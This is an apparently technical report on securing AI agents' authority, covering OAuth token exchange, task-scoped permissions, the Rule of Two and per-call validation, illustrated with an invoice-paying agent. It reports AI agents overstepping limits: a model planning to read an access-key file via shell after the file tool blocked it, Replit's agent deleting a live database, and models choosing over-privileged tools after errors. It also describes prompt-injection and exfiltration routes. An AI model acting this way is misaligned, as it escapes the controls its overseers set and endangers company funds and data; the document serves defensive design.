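The payment server may have to call a separate payment system to move the money. Forwarding the agent's token would be the easiest way to authenticate there, but an attacker who compromised the payment system could then collect these tokens and try them on the payment server. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from forwarding tokens like this, but tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) points out that the protocol leaves developers to decide how the server should act for the user instead.

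Token exchange solves this if both systems support it. The payment server sends the authorisation server the token it received along with its own, and gets a new token with the payment system as its audience. The new token lists the payment server as the current actor and can list the invoice agent as an earlier one. If the payment server consists of several small programs, Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens between them. These can fix details such as the amount, so someone who finds the token for a €3,200 payment can't use it for €32,000.

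Sub-agents raise a similar problem. The invoice agent might start one to read a batch of fifty invoices, and the simplest way to give it access is to let it use the invoice agent's credentials. Minutes of a July 2026 meeting of the IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, describe the result: every request appears to come from the parent agent. One invoice with a prompt injection could then lead the sub-agent to make a payment. It is safer to give the sub-agent its own identifier and a token that only lets it read invoices. The relevant fields would be:

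```json
{
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the sub-agent, and the inner one identifies its parent, the invoice agent. Under RFC 8693, the receiving service must base its decision on Dana and the sub-agent and treat the parent's identity as information only. A company therefore can't use the inner `act` to enforce a rule that accepts the sub-agent only when the invoice agent started it.

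The record of the chain may also be incomplete. A draft submitted to the IETF notes that token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate a chain of actors over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. Proof of possession doesn't solve this problem if the sub-agent runs inside its parent's process, where it can use the parent's key.

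A scheduled task may run without anyone directing it. If the invoice agent pays approved invoices every Monday at 6 a.m., the company could store a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that lets the harness obtain new access tokens in Dana's name while she is away. The log would then show Dana delegating payments that she may know nothing about. The log is more accurate if the agent acts on its own behalf. OAuth allows this through its client credentials grant, in which the agent authenticates itself and receives a token that names it as the subject and has no `act` field. The company still has to name someone who answers for the payments, such as the head of accounts payable.

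Delegation is still the better choice when Dana asks on Tuesday for invoice 4417 to be paid on Friday, because she chose that payment. The authorisation server should check on Friday that she still works in accounts before it issues the payment token. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as part of its support for long-running work. At the July IETF meeting, participants discussed a way to serve absent users without refresh tokens, but several thought a different working group should handle it.

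In a replay attack, someone copies a valid request and sends it again. The token and signature are genuine because the copy is exact. For the payment server to detect the replay, the agent has to include a unique number in each signed request, and the server has to store the numbers it has already handled until those requests expire. If a connection fails and the harness resends a request, the same check lets the server return the earlier result instead of paying twice.

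A check for replays won't stop the agent from making a fresh request to pay an invoice it has already paid, since that request has a new number and signature. The payment system should also refuse to pay the same invoice twice, which is how accounts departments dealt with this problem long before agents.

### How settled the standards are

OAuth and SPIFFE are well established, but the rules for combining them in agents are still being developed. Authorisation remains optional in the Model Context Protocol. Servers that communicate over HTTP should follow the OAuth rules, while a server that exchanges data directly with a program on the same machine takes its credentials from its environment. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that audience checks are still widely omitted. A company can test whether its payment server makes this check by sending it a valid token issued for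 another service, which the server should refuse.

The protocol's authorisation rules don't list token exchange among the standards they build on, so a server can follow them without receiving any indication that an agent acted for Dana. For companies with many servers, *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension released in June that lets a company's login system grant access to approved servers centrally.

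The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI, combines existing standards and proposes no new protocol. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted it, and by September 2026 had replaced it with a working group draft. Adoption gives the draft more standing than an individual proposal, but it may still change.

Some specialists dispute its premise. According to the minutes of the July IETF meeting, one participant opposed adoption because the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that an agent with only a client identifier and a secret counts as a workload. The second objection matters in practice to a company that rents an agent from a provider, because the company can't collect evidence about a process on someone else's server. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes that the company decide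 once to trust an issuer run by the provider. The issuer then vouches for each agent under a separate identifier, so a new agent needs no registration of its own. Carleton works for Anthropic, which would benefit from this arrangement, but companies that rent agents probably would too.

When agents belong to different companies, each company must also decide which credential issuers to trust. If Norvik's billing agent contacted the invoice agent, the company would need to know who may issue credentials on Norvik's behalf. The OpenID Foundation recommends its own standard, OpenID Federation, in which recognised authorities publish signed information about issuers and their keys. The foundation acknowledges that the standard does not prevent prompt injection or replace checks at a gateway.

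In a February 2026 concept paper, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds demonstration systems with industry, proposed a project on how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The OpenID Foundation also sees a use for the NCCoE's work on digital driving licences, because such credentials could help tie an agent to a verified person.

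### Signing each call

An access token covers every call the agent makes until the token expires. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, have the caller sign each call separately, along with the policy that applies to it:

```
Invocation = (Args, Policy, MAC)
MAC        = Sign(K, Args || Policy)
```

`Args` are the arguments of the call, `Policy` identifies a set of rules, `K` is the caller's key, and `||` joins the two texts before signing. For the invoice agent, the arguments would include Norvik's account number and the amount. If anyone changed the account number on the way to the payment server or substituted a more lenient policy, the signature would no longer match.

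The receiver checks the signature, confirms that the policy is the one the caller signed, and evaluates the call against the rules. It works out those rules itself by combining the company's policies with the tool's own, and the stricter limit applies. If the company allowed payments up to €10,000 and the tool only €5,000, the limit would be €5,000. Each signature also covers a sequence number, and the receiver rejects any number that isn't higher than the last to prevent replays.

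After each call, the tool signs its result, which a later tool can require as proof that the earlier step took place. For example, `create_payment` could require signed proof that `lookup_vendor` had run. Then, even if someone changed "and" to "or" in a tool description, the agent could not create a payment without looking up the vendor record.

When one agent delegates to another, the second receives only the permissions that the first grants and that the second is entitled to hold. For example, an invoice reader that isn't entitled to make payments couldn't get that permission from the invoice agent, even if a prompt injection led the invoice agent to offer it.

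Signing and verifying take about 0.1 milliseconds each, so speed is not an obstacle. In 174 test cases, the system blocked every attack and no legitimate calls. However, these cases are 18 attack variants repeated across different agent frameworks and settings. Rajagopalan and Rao, one of whom works for the security company MACAW, designed both the system and the tests. Their guarantees also assume that nobody can bypass the component that performs the checks. More worryingly for a company with many tools, a tool that nobody has written rules for would accept any correctly signed call unless a broader company policy forbade it.

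### A valid token in a hijacked agent

The seven checks establish who is calling, but not whether the call is what Dana wanted. If text on invoice 4417 leads the agent to pay a thief's account, the call still passes all seven, because the real agent is acting on a real request from Dana. Signing the arguments doesn't prevent this, because the agent chose the thief's account before it signed.

Rajagopalan and Rao describe a similar case, in which text in a financial document leads an agent to request a file called `credentials.db`. The request has a valid signature, but the file tool rejects it because a policy forbids any path containing the word "credential". If that were the only rule, the agent could still read a list of passwords in a file called `notes.txt`.

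A confirmation from Dana can help if it covers the exact payment. Kasselman and colleagues want the authorisation server to obtain her approval itself, for instance through a notification on her phone. They don't accept a click on "allow" in the agent's own window as sufficient authorisation. If the notification showed the account and amount, and the new token were valid only for those, a hijacked agent couldn't redirect the money after she approved it. Dana would still have to notice that the account wasn't Norvik's.

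Even without such a confirmation, delegation makes the theft easier to investigate, because the log links the payment to Dana's task and to one agent. The company can also disable that agent while Dana keeps working. But the size of the loss depends on what the agent was allowed to do.

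## Giving an agent only the authority its task needs

If Dana asks the invoice agent to pay Norvik €3,200, least privilege means authorizing the agent to make only that payment and having software outside the model enforce that restriction. The €5,000 limit on `create_payment` is much looser because it applies to any supplier.

### Three limits that resemble least privilege

A company can also limit which tools an agent has, what it may do without asking, and what its running program can access. These limits help, but an agent under all three can still have too much authority.

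The choice of tools limits what an agent can do, but least privilege also depends on what each tool can act on. An agent whose only tool is `create_payment` is over-privileged if it can pay 300 suppliers when its task concerns one. An agent with forty tools can satisfy least privilege if each tool works only on invoice 4417.

Approval rules, such as the one for payments over €1,000, limit the agent's autonomy but leave its authority over smaller payments unchanged. It could still pay €999 to the wrong supplier without asking.

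Isolation restricts the files, programs and networks that the agent's process can reach. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives an example of why this matters in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his blog posts. In a test of Antigravity, Google's coding environment, the file tool blocked access to a file of access keys, so the model planned to read it with a shell command instead. The restriction applied only to the file tool, so the process could still reach the file. Isolation can't block everything an agent might misuse, because even a well-isolated invoice agent has to reach the payment server.

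### Why a job role is too broad

Role-based access control gives everyone in the accounts department the permissions that accounts work might require. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, considers this a compromise that companies made because they couldn't issue each human employee new permissions for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text that software can read, so a company can now narrow the agent's permissions for each task.

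Roles also rely on people not using every permission they have. Dana could pay any of 300 suppliers today, but she has no reason to pay one whose invoice she hasn't seen, and she would have to explain it if she did. An agent, however, may use any permission it holds, either because hostile text steers it or because the model picks a more powerful tool than the task needs.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured the second tendency in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to privilege, such as a connection error. Six of the eleven models tested used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude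 4.6 Sonnet.

Failures made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool at once in only five tasks, but did so in another 35 after trying two of the low-privilege tools. Prompt instructions gave only limited protection in these cases. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that ten leading models regularly chose more powerful tools than their tasks required. Newer models may do better, but the risk that an invoice agent will respond to a network error by using an administrator's tool is a good reason not to give it that tool.

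Telling the model how powerful each tool is might help. The Model Context Protocol's annotations could carry such hints, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use them. Even if agents do, neither hints nor system prompts can replace an enforced limit.

### Role, agent, task or call

| Authority granted per | What stays open | Main cost |
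|---|---|---|
| Role | Everything that anyone in the department might need, at all times | Very little, since the lists usually exist already |
| Agent | Everything this agent might need for any of its tasks | A separate list for each agent, with a review when its work changes |
| Task | Whatever the task's limits allow until it ends | Something has to turn each request into permissions, and its mistakes block work |
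| Call | The permitted call itself, which may rest on false information | A fresh decision on every call, including arguments nobody may know in advance |

Suppose the company has 2,000 invoices on file, 300 suppliers and 500 employees. It has already introduced the controls on accounts, orders, emails and daily totals that came out of its risk analysis. A policy by role might look like this:

```
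role accounts_agent              # valid until someone removes it
  allow read_invoice    any invoice
  allow lookup_vendor   any supplier
  allow create_payment  any supplier with an approved order,
                        account = account in vendor record,
                        amount <= 5000, total <= 20000 a day
  allow send_email      any company address
  refuse everything else
```

When Dana makes her request, a policy by task could replace it:

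```
task pay_4417 for Dana           # ends after payment or in 5 minutes
  allow read_invoice    4417
  allow lookup_vendor   Norvik
  allow create_payment  invoice 4417, supplier Norvik, approved order,
                        account = account in vendor record,
                        amount = 3200, once
  allow send_email      Dana, once
  refuse everything else
```

The access token could carry this grant, or the gateway could store it under the task's number.

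| What the agent can do | By role | By task |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices it can read | 2,000 | 1 |
| Supplier records it can read | 300 | 1 |
| Suppliers it can pay | Up to 300 | 1 |
| Most it can pay out | €20,000 a day | €3,200 |
| People it can email | 500 | 1 |
| Duration | Until someone removes the role | Five minutes at most |

Under the task policy, the agent could still pay Norvik for an approved order that never arrived, or send Dana a false report.

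The task policy is tight because it fixes the arguments as well as the tools. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) gives a looser formal definition of a task's permissions:

$$\Pi = \{(s, x) : s \in \text{tools}(t),\ x \in \text{actions}(t, s)\}$$

Here $t$ is the task, $s$ is a tool it needs and $x$ is a kind of action on that tool, such as reading or writing. The grant lasts only as long as the task. For invoice 4417, $\Pi$ contains four pairs: read invoices, read supplier records, create payments and send emails. The invoice agent's role has the same four, so this definition alone would still give the agent access to every supplier during the task.

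*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of ordinary access tokens, because they permit payments in general, like the scope in Dana's token. A spending limit doesn't solve this, because an agent told to pay $100 isn't authorized to pay $499, even though a $500 cap would allow it.

Some arguments, such as the amount in "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", aren't known when the task begins, so nobody can write them into a grant beforehand. Under PAuth, the system Sharma and colleagues propose, Chase's server reads the user's task and works out a formula for the payment it should receive. Citi's server signs the balance it reports so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about a payment of $101 or one to anyone else.

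PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in a test and blocked all 634 altered calls. Its developers built the benchmark themselves by extending an existing one, and they assumed that requests are unambiguous and that each server's language model translates them correctly. Every service would also need such a model, which would be hard to add to an old payment system. For the invoice agent, ordinary code can take the amount from the purchase order instead.

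### What task grants cost

Noyan tested how well a small language model can choose the permissions a task needs. The test used an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders. After training on 500 examples, the model predicted the permissions needed for each of 100 new task descriptions. The agent received only the predicted permissions that its department's role also allowed.

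Each permission counted for one to three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions scored 31. Role lists alone removed 27.9% of those points, and adding predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. The predictions therefore removed 78% of the points that would remain in a company that already uses roles.

However, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. At that rate, an accounts department with 1,000 tasks a month would have about 230 fail or wait for someone to grant more permissions. The score doesn't reflect this because every removed permission raises it, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use that required, among other things, that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission they needed. None of the settings fully met the standard.

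Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, gave too few permissions for only 11% of tasks in one setting, but gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need. The most useful change was to replace one prediction with a fixed list of departments or recipients. When an allow-list replaced the small model's prediction of whether an agent could email outsiders, the share of tasks given too few permissions fell from 21% to 18%, and precision rose. This suggests companies should write rules for their common tasks and use a model only for the rest.

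The risk of prompt injection also depends on what the model reads before it grants authority. If it reads only Dana's request, an injection on the invoice can't enlarge the grant because the agent hasn't opened the invoice yet. But if the task arrives in an outside email, an attacker can influence its description, and Noyan expects the model to grant whatever a poisoned description appears to need.

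### Narrowing a grant in practice

Separating read access from write access is usually the easiest improvement. The invoice agent could use one credential that only reads supplier records and another that only creates payments. A bug in `lookup_vendor` then couldn't change Norvik's bank account.

Permission to read can also be too broad. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the user who asked. In Noyan's test, permission to read the database made up a quarter of all unnecessary grants. That one permission covered both harmless and highly sensitive records, so the model couldn't grant access to one without the other. Noyan recommends splitting the permission by sensitivity.

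Temporary grants keep permissions from accumulating, because they expire when the task ends and nobody has to remember to revoke them. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, servers request more access as they gain features, but nobody revokes it when a feature is removed. For a month-end run of 60 invoices, the company could issue one grant that lists all 60 with their amounts, so that the agent doesn't need a new one every five minutes.

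Credentials belong outside the model's context, and preferably outside the agent's process. The model can produce a `create_payment` call without a key, and the gateway can add the key after checking the call. Coding agents often need access to some credentials to run programs. For these, Willison recommends accounts with a strict spending limit and no access to live systems.

Limits on network destinations are meant to stop stolen data from leaving, but several have failed because the list of allowed destinations was too broad. Antigravity's default list included a public site where anyone can collect incoming requests. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved domains, but one of those was Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could also have an account. A company can avoid the second problem if its gateway attaches the company's own credential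 to each request and rejects any other credential, which limits the agent to the company's account instead of the whole domain.

The task policy for invoice 4417 has a similar weakness. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and that opening such a message could send data to an outsider through the images in it. An email to Dana is therefore safe only if her mail program doesn't load outside images, or if `send_email` sends plain text.

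### Permissions that are harmless only when apart

Reviewing permissions one at a time will miss leaks that need two of them, such as the path from `lookup_vendor` to `send_email`. The invoice agent's four tools form six possible pairs, but forty tools would form 780, and some leaks need three steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies limiting the combined effect of permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems.

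One remedy is to forbid certain pairs of permissions. Noyan tried three such rules, one of which removed web access from any agent that could also read the database, except in the data department. The rules changed nothing when the model had already narrowed the permissions, because no forbidden pairs remained.

Applying the rules to whole roles blocked 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks and 22% of the security department's. Across the company, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks never used both permissions in a forbidden pair. They were blocked because their department's role contained both. Noyan therefore suggests refusing one permission only after an agent has used the other. This should avoid almost all of the unnecessary refusals, but it has not been tested.

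Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns more generally against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who writes the untrusted content can use it to make the model send them the private data. A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

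Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also includes actions that send no data anywhere, such as deleting a record. An agent that needs all three properties should have human supervision or another reliable check. A rule for the Chromium browser partly inspired Meta's. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates that rule to 2019. It lets Chromium's developers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

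The invoice agent has all three of Meta's properties, since it reads invoices from strangers, has access to supplier records and makes payments. The company could split it into two agents. The first would have access only to the invoice and would report only its number, the supplier number and the amount. Ordinary code would check that all three are numbers in the expected format. The second would make the payment without seeing the invoice's text. A number in a fixed format can hardly contain an instruction, but it can be false, so the payment would still have to match a purchase order.

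### Objections to the Rule of Two

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (simonw, 2025) objected that the rule treats the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. An agent that only reads the public web and posts on the company's social media account, for example, could publish an attacker's message. Meta might answer that the account is a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. But if almost anything worth changing counts as sensitive, the rule forbids more than its diagram suggests.

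The rule also targets only prompt injection. Meta's example of an agent with B and C is a coding agent that can change live systems but reads only material from trusted authors. That agent could still delete a live database, as Replit's agent did without reading anything hostile. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address mistakes or excessive privileges and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

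Another objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. Meta concedes that some tasks will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes with nobody available to approve their actions. Switching between pairs of properties during a task can help. An agent might research a supplier on the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. It may still follow a hostile instruction it read on the web when it works with those files, but it can no longer send anything out.

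The newest objection is that models are now good enough to make the rule unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code decides which actions need no approval. In July 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent models succeeded, and an Anthropic employee described this as "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such system could detect a harmful software package if installing it looks like a normal step in a task.

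Even if the 720 attempts had been independent random samples, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker would keep trying new ones. The remaining risk may be acceptable for an agent that summarises public reports, but for an agent that can pay out €20,000 a day, the restrictions imposed by the Rule of Two are minor compared with that risk.

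### When permissions combine across agents

Splitting an agent in two reduces what each can do, but the two may still influence each other. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is therefore insufficient for companies with several agents. A permission review covers what one agent can access, while Parisel also considers what that agent could cause through the agents it can influence.

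The theory begins with a map of the company as a tree. The whole company is at depth 0, its divisions are at depth 1, departments are below those, and individual files and systems are at the ends. The distance between actions $a$ and $b$ on different resources is

$$d(a,b) = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ is between 1 and 2, with higher values for more sensitive resources. Parisel calls this distance a blast radius, but it measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation and not how much harm an action could do. In his example, Finance and Engineering belong to the same division at depth 1, so two sensitive resources with $F = 1.75$ are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, apart. If they were in different divisions, the distance would be 0.875.

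One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The theory counts this as a link only if their permissions also span at least a chosen distance, called θ. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach through such links. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

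1. No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a second chosen limit.
2. The company has explicitly authorised every link.
3. No agents can combine their permissions in a forbidden way, for example when one can influence another's decision to give it access.

Parisel illustrates the third condition with one agent that requests the release of a resource and another that decides whether to grant it. The first can write to the evidence that the second reads. Both stay within the limit on distance, and a review of either agent alone would find nothing wrong, but the requester can influence the decision on its own request. The same could happen if the invoice agent wrote notes that a purchasing agent read before approving orders. The rule that every payment needs an approved order would then offer less protection than it seems to.

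But Parisel's settings would miss this case if both agents worked in Finance. The distance between two resources in one department is at most 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06, which is below the example's θ of 0.22, so no link would be recorded and the pair would never be tested. A lower θ would catch it but would also create many more links to review. For payments, it is simpler to forbid any agent that makes them from writing to anything an approving agent reads, however close together the two are.

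Parisel acknowledges that the theory also treats reading a record and deleting it as equally distant from everything else. The example is invented, and nobody has yet shown how many false alarms the method would raise in a real company. The most useful part of the method may be its map of which agents can write to what other agents read, which a company can draw without the mathematics.

### How over-privileged deployed agents are

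Most of the evidence about companies comes from surveys. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on one by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. The 65% in the title is indirect evidence of over-privilege, because an agent can act outside its intended scope only if its permissions allow it. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026), 94% of those surveyed were confident that their agents stayed within scope, but only 32.7% had implemented least privilege.

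Other surveys suggest that many companies would not notice the problem. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) cites a study by the software company Syskit in which 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action. These figures depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit.

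Direct measurements are rarer. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, and confirmed that 6,590 of them (about 10%) did more than their purpose required, for example by collecting extra data. The count does not show how many companies use these skills.

Over-privilege was common before agents. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) studied serverless applications, which consist of small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Developers had granted these applications 538,390 permissions, but an automated analysis found that 1,896 were enough. Much of the excess came from wildcards, which grant every action of a certain kind at once. These were conventional programs with fixed needs, so uncertainty about what they would do can't explain the excess. Developers probably granted broad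 permissions because it was convenient, and that reason applies just as much to agents.

### The case against tight grants

The main objection to least privilege for agents is that it may make a company less secure. The argument has five steps:

1. Agents are useful because they can handle tasks that nobody specified in detail, so the company can't know in advance what an agent will need.
2. Any grant fixed in advance will therefore sometimes leave out a necessary permission.
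3. The missing permission stops useful work.
4. Staff whose work keeps stopping will turn to agents that the company doesn't control.
5. An uncontrolled agent is more dangerous than an approved one with too many permissions.

The objection's first step is true of some agents, such as a research assistant that may need almost any source. But the invoice agent uses the same four tools every day and takes most of their arguments from a purchase order. The objection is therefore weakest for repetitive work with money or records, where excess authority also does the most damage.

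The second and third steps are well supported. Noyan found that 23% of tasks were given less authority than they needed, which is too many for most departments, and even predictable work has exceptions. For example, if invoice 4417 refers to an earlier credit note, the agent has to read a second document that the task policy forbids.

The fourth step is plausible but harder to establish. *Shadow Agents, Standing Privileges, and the Governance Gap Between Deployment and Discovery* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) treats uncontrolled "shadow agents" and permanent permissions as related governance problems. But staff can also adopt an outside agent because it is better or because the company offers none. The fifth step is often right, since the company can't revoke the access of an agent it doesn't know about. But this is a reason to make the approved agent convenient, which doesn't have to mean giving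 it broad permissions.

The best answer is to grant more permissions on request. The agent starts with narrow permissions. When it reaches the credit note, the gateway refuses the call and identifies the missing permission. A fixed rule can immediately approve small additions, such as reading another document from the same supplier that Dana is allowed to see. A request to pay a second supplier would go to a person for approval. Any extra permission ends with the task.

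However, people approve too many such requests. In the experiment *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% of the excessive actions they saw when the system relied on human approval, while those who had written their own permission policies beforehand approved 67%. In an early sample, these policies also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than human approval did, although only 16 people in that sample had written one. It therefore seems better for the security team to write the rules and for the owner of the data or money to decide on exceptions.

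The gateway should also report to the agent whether a call was refused or failed for another reason. In tests by Yang and colleagues, connection errors led models to choose more powerful tools, and an agent that can request permissions might respond to an error by requesting more.

Companies may have to build much of this themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared 21 research systems with five commercial agents. In the commercial agents, the only alternative to constant permission requests was usually an AI model that decided for the user, and users couldn't always control it. Most of the commercial agents offered some way to change or revoke permissions later, but few of the research systems did.

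A company can reduce the number of blocked tasks by testing a task policy before enforcing it. Noyan describes an observe-only mode, in which the system records the calls it would have refused but lets them through. The accounts department could run the task policy this way for a month while the role policy and its limits stay in force. If the log shows that one invoice in ten refers to a credit note, the team can add credit notes to the grant before enforcing the task policy.

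## Checking each call before it runs

A task grant has no effect unless software checks the agent's actions against it. In call validation, the gateway decides, outside the model, whether a call with its specific arguments may run at that moment.

Checking each call just before it runs can catch changes that a single check when the agent starts would miss. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that authority may change after a check. With agents, the relevant facts change too, sometimes because of the agent's own work. Suppose that when Dana makes her request at 10:00, Norvik's order is open and the department has paid out €14,000 that day. By 10:04, a buyer may have cancelled the order, or other payments may have brought the total to €19,000. Either change is a reason to refuse a payment that was acceptable at 10:00.

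Some facts aren't available when a task starts, as the Citi balance in PAuth's example showed. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to refund "the person who sent me money last week". Both the recipient and the amount are in a transaction history that the agent hasn't read yet. The tool may also change during the task. In a small experiment reported in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), nine of 16 completed calls reached a different release of the tool from the one whose schema the model had seen.

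### Six stages for one payment

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe how a work-order management system with 85 tools checks its agents' calls. Each call goes through six stages, shown here for `create_payment`:

1. **Schema.** The arguments must have the right form. An amount written as text fails, and so does €50,000 when the schema's maximum is 5,000.
2. **Capability.** The agent's role must include this tool.
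3. **Object scope.** The role must also cover the particular object. In Pan and Hou's system, a store manager can search only their own stores' tickets. The invoice agent might be limited to one subsidiary's invoices.
4. **Risk.** The system adjusts the tool's usual risk level to the circumstances of the call.
5. **Approval.** If the risk is too high, the call waits for a person.
6. **Execution.** The tool runs, and its changes take effect together or not at all.

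This order puts the cheapest checks first and the person last, so nobody has to consider a call that a fixed rule would refuse.

A thief's account number would pass schema validation because it has the same format as Norvik's. *Secure tool calling*, a guide for practitioners, therefore recommends a second check on whether each value makes sense for this task and this caller. It also advises refusing any argument that the schema doesn't list.

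The risk stage uses simple arithmetic:

$$\text{risk} = \text{clamp}\Big(\text{base} + \sum_i \delta_i,\ 0,\ 3\Big)$$

The base is the tool's usual level, from 0 (low) to 3 (critical), and "clamp" keeps the result within that range. Each $\delta_i$ adds or subtracts one level. An irreversible action adds a level, as does one that affects more than ten records. An action on a single record subtracts a level, as does one confined to the caller's own store. A result of 2 or more requires approval.

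These factors suit maintenance tickets better than payments. Suppose the company rates `create_payment` as high risk (2). The payment for invoice 4417 is irreversible (+1), but it concerns one invoice (−1) and stays within one department (−1), so it scores 1 and runs without approval. A payment to a thief would get the same score, so an accounts department needs other factors, such as the amount and whether the supplier's bank details have changed recently.

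Pan and Hou's system stores a snapshot of a call's arguments while the call waits for approval and later runs exactly that snapshot, so the agent can't alter the call after someone has approved it. But the circumstances can change during the wait. If the agent proposes a payment at 10:00 and a manager approves it at 14:00, the gateway should check the order and the daily total again before it lets the payment through.

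### Destination binding

Destination binding limits where an action can send money or data. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) requires every destination in a call that changes something to appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory. Destinations include email addresses, bank accounts and web addresses. The system builds the directory before the agent reads any hostile text, so a prompt injection can't add an entry.

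Restricting `create_payment` to the account in the vendor record is a strict form of destination binding. If the rule accepted any account in the directory, the agent could send Norvik's €3,200 to one of the other 299 suppliers. The account has to match the supplier named in the call, and that supplier has to match the order.

How well a rule works depends heavily on the source it checks against. *Environment Steering* (2026) includes a rule that lets a shopping agent pay only an account number that appears in a bill it has fetched. This stops a malicious product review from supplying the account number. But if a thief has changed the number on the bill, the rule still allows the payment. A shopper may have no better source than the bill, but a company usually has supplier records to check against.

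*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses the structure of tool results to decide which destinations to trust. An email, for example, arrives with its sender in a separate field and its body as free text. The agent may write to an address if the user named it, or if a read-only tool returned it in a field meant for identities and it doesn't also appear in free text. The agent can therefore reply to the sender but can't write to an address suggested in the body. SPILLWAY also looks for claims that a payee's bank account has changed and removes them, along with the proposed account, before the model reads the text.

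The method assumes that attackers can write free text but generally can't fill in the identity fields. That assumption would fail if `read_invoice` copied the account number from the invoice into a field called `recipient`. If the tool returned no other text, a thief's account would then look trustworthy. Lim and colleagues exclude tools that put an attacker's values into identity fields, so the company should find out who can write to each field, whatever its label.

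Destination binding also causes false denials. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the meeting notes, the rule refuses the address because it is in free text. SPILLWAY passes some refused calls to a second model, which checks whether the user's request implies the recipient and content. The second model never considers a destination from text that the system has removed. Without the removal step, it approved a transfer to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill". For payments, sending such cases to a person is safer.

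### Intent binding

Intent binding requires a risky action to match what the user asked for. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes a principal's permission to take an action from the action's relevance to the declared task. The person who starts the session declares the task in advance, and the declaration can only narrow the agent's authority. If Dana's task names a supplier that the agent's role doesn't let it pay, the agent still can't pay that supplier.

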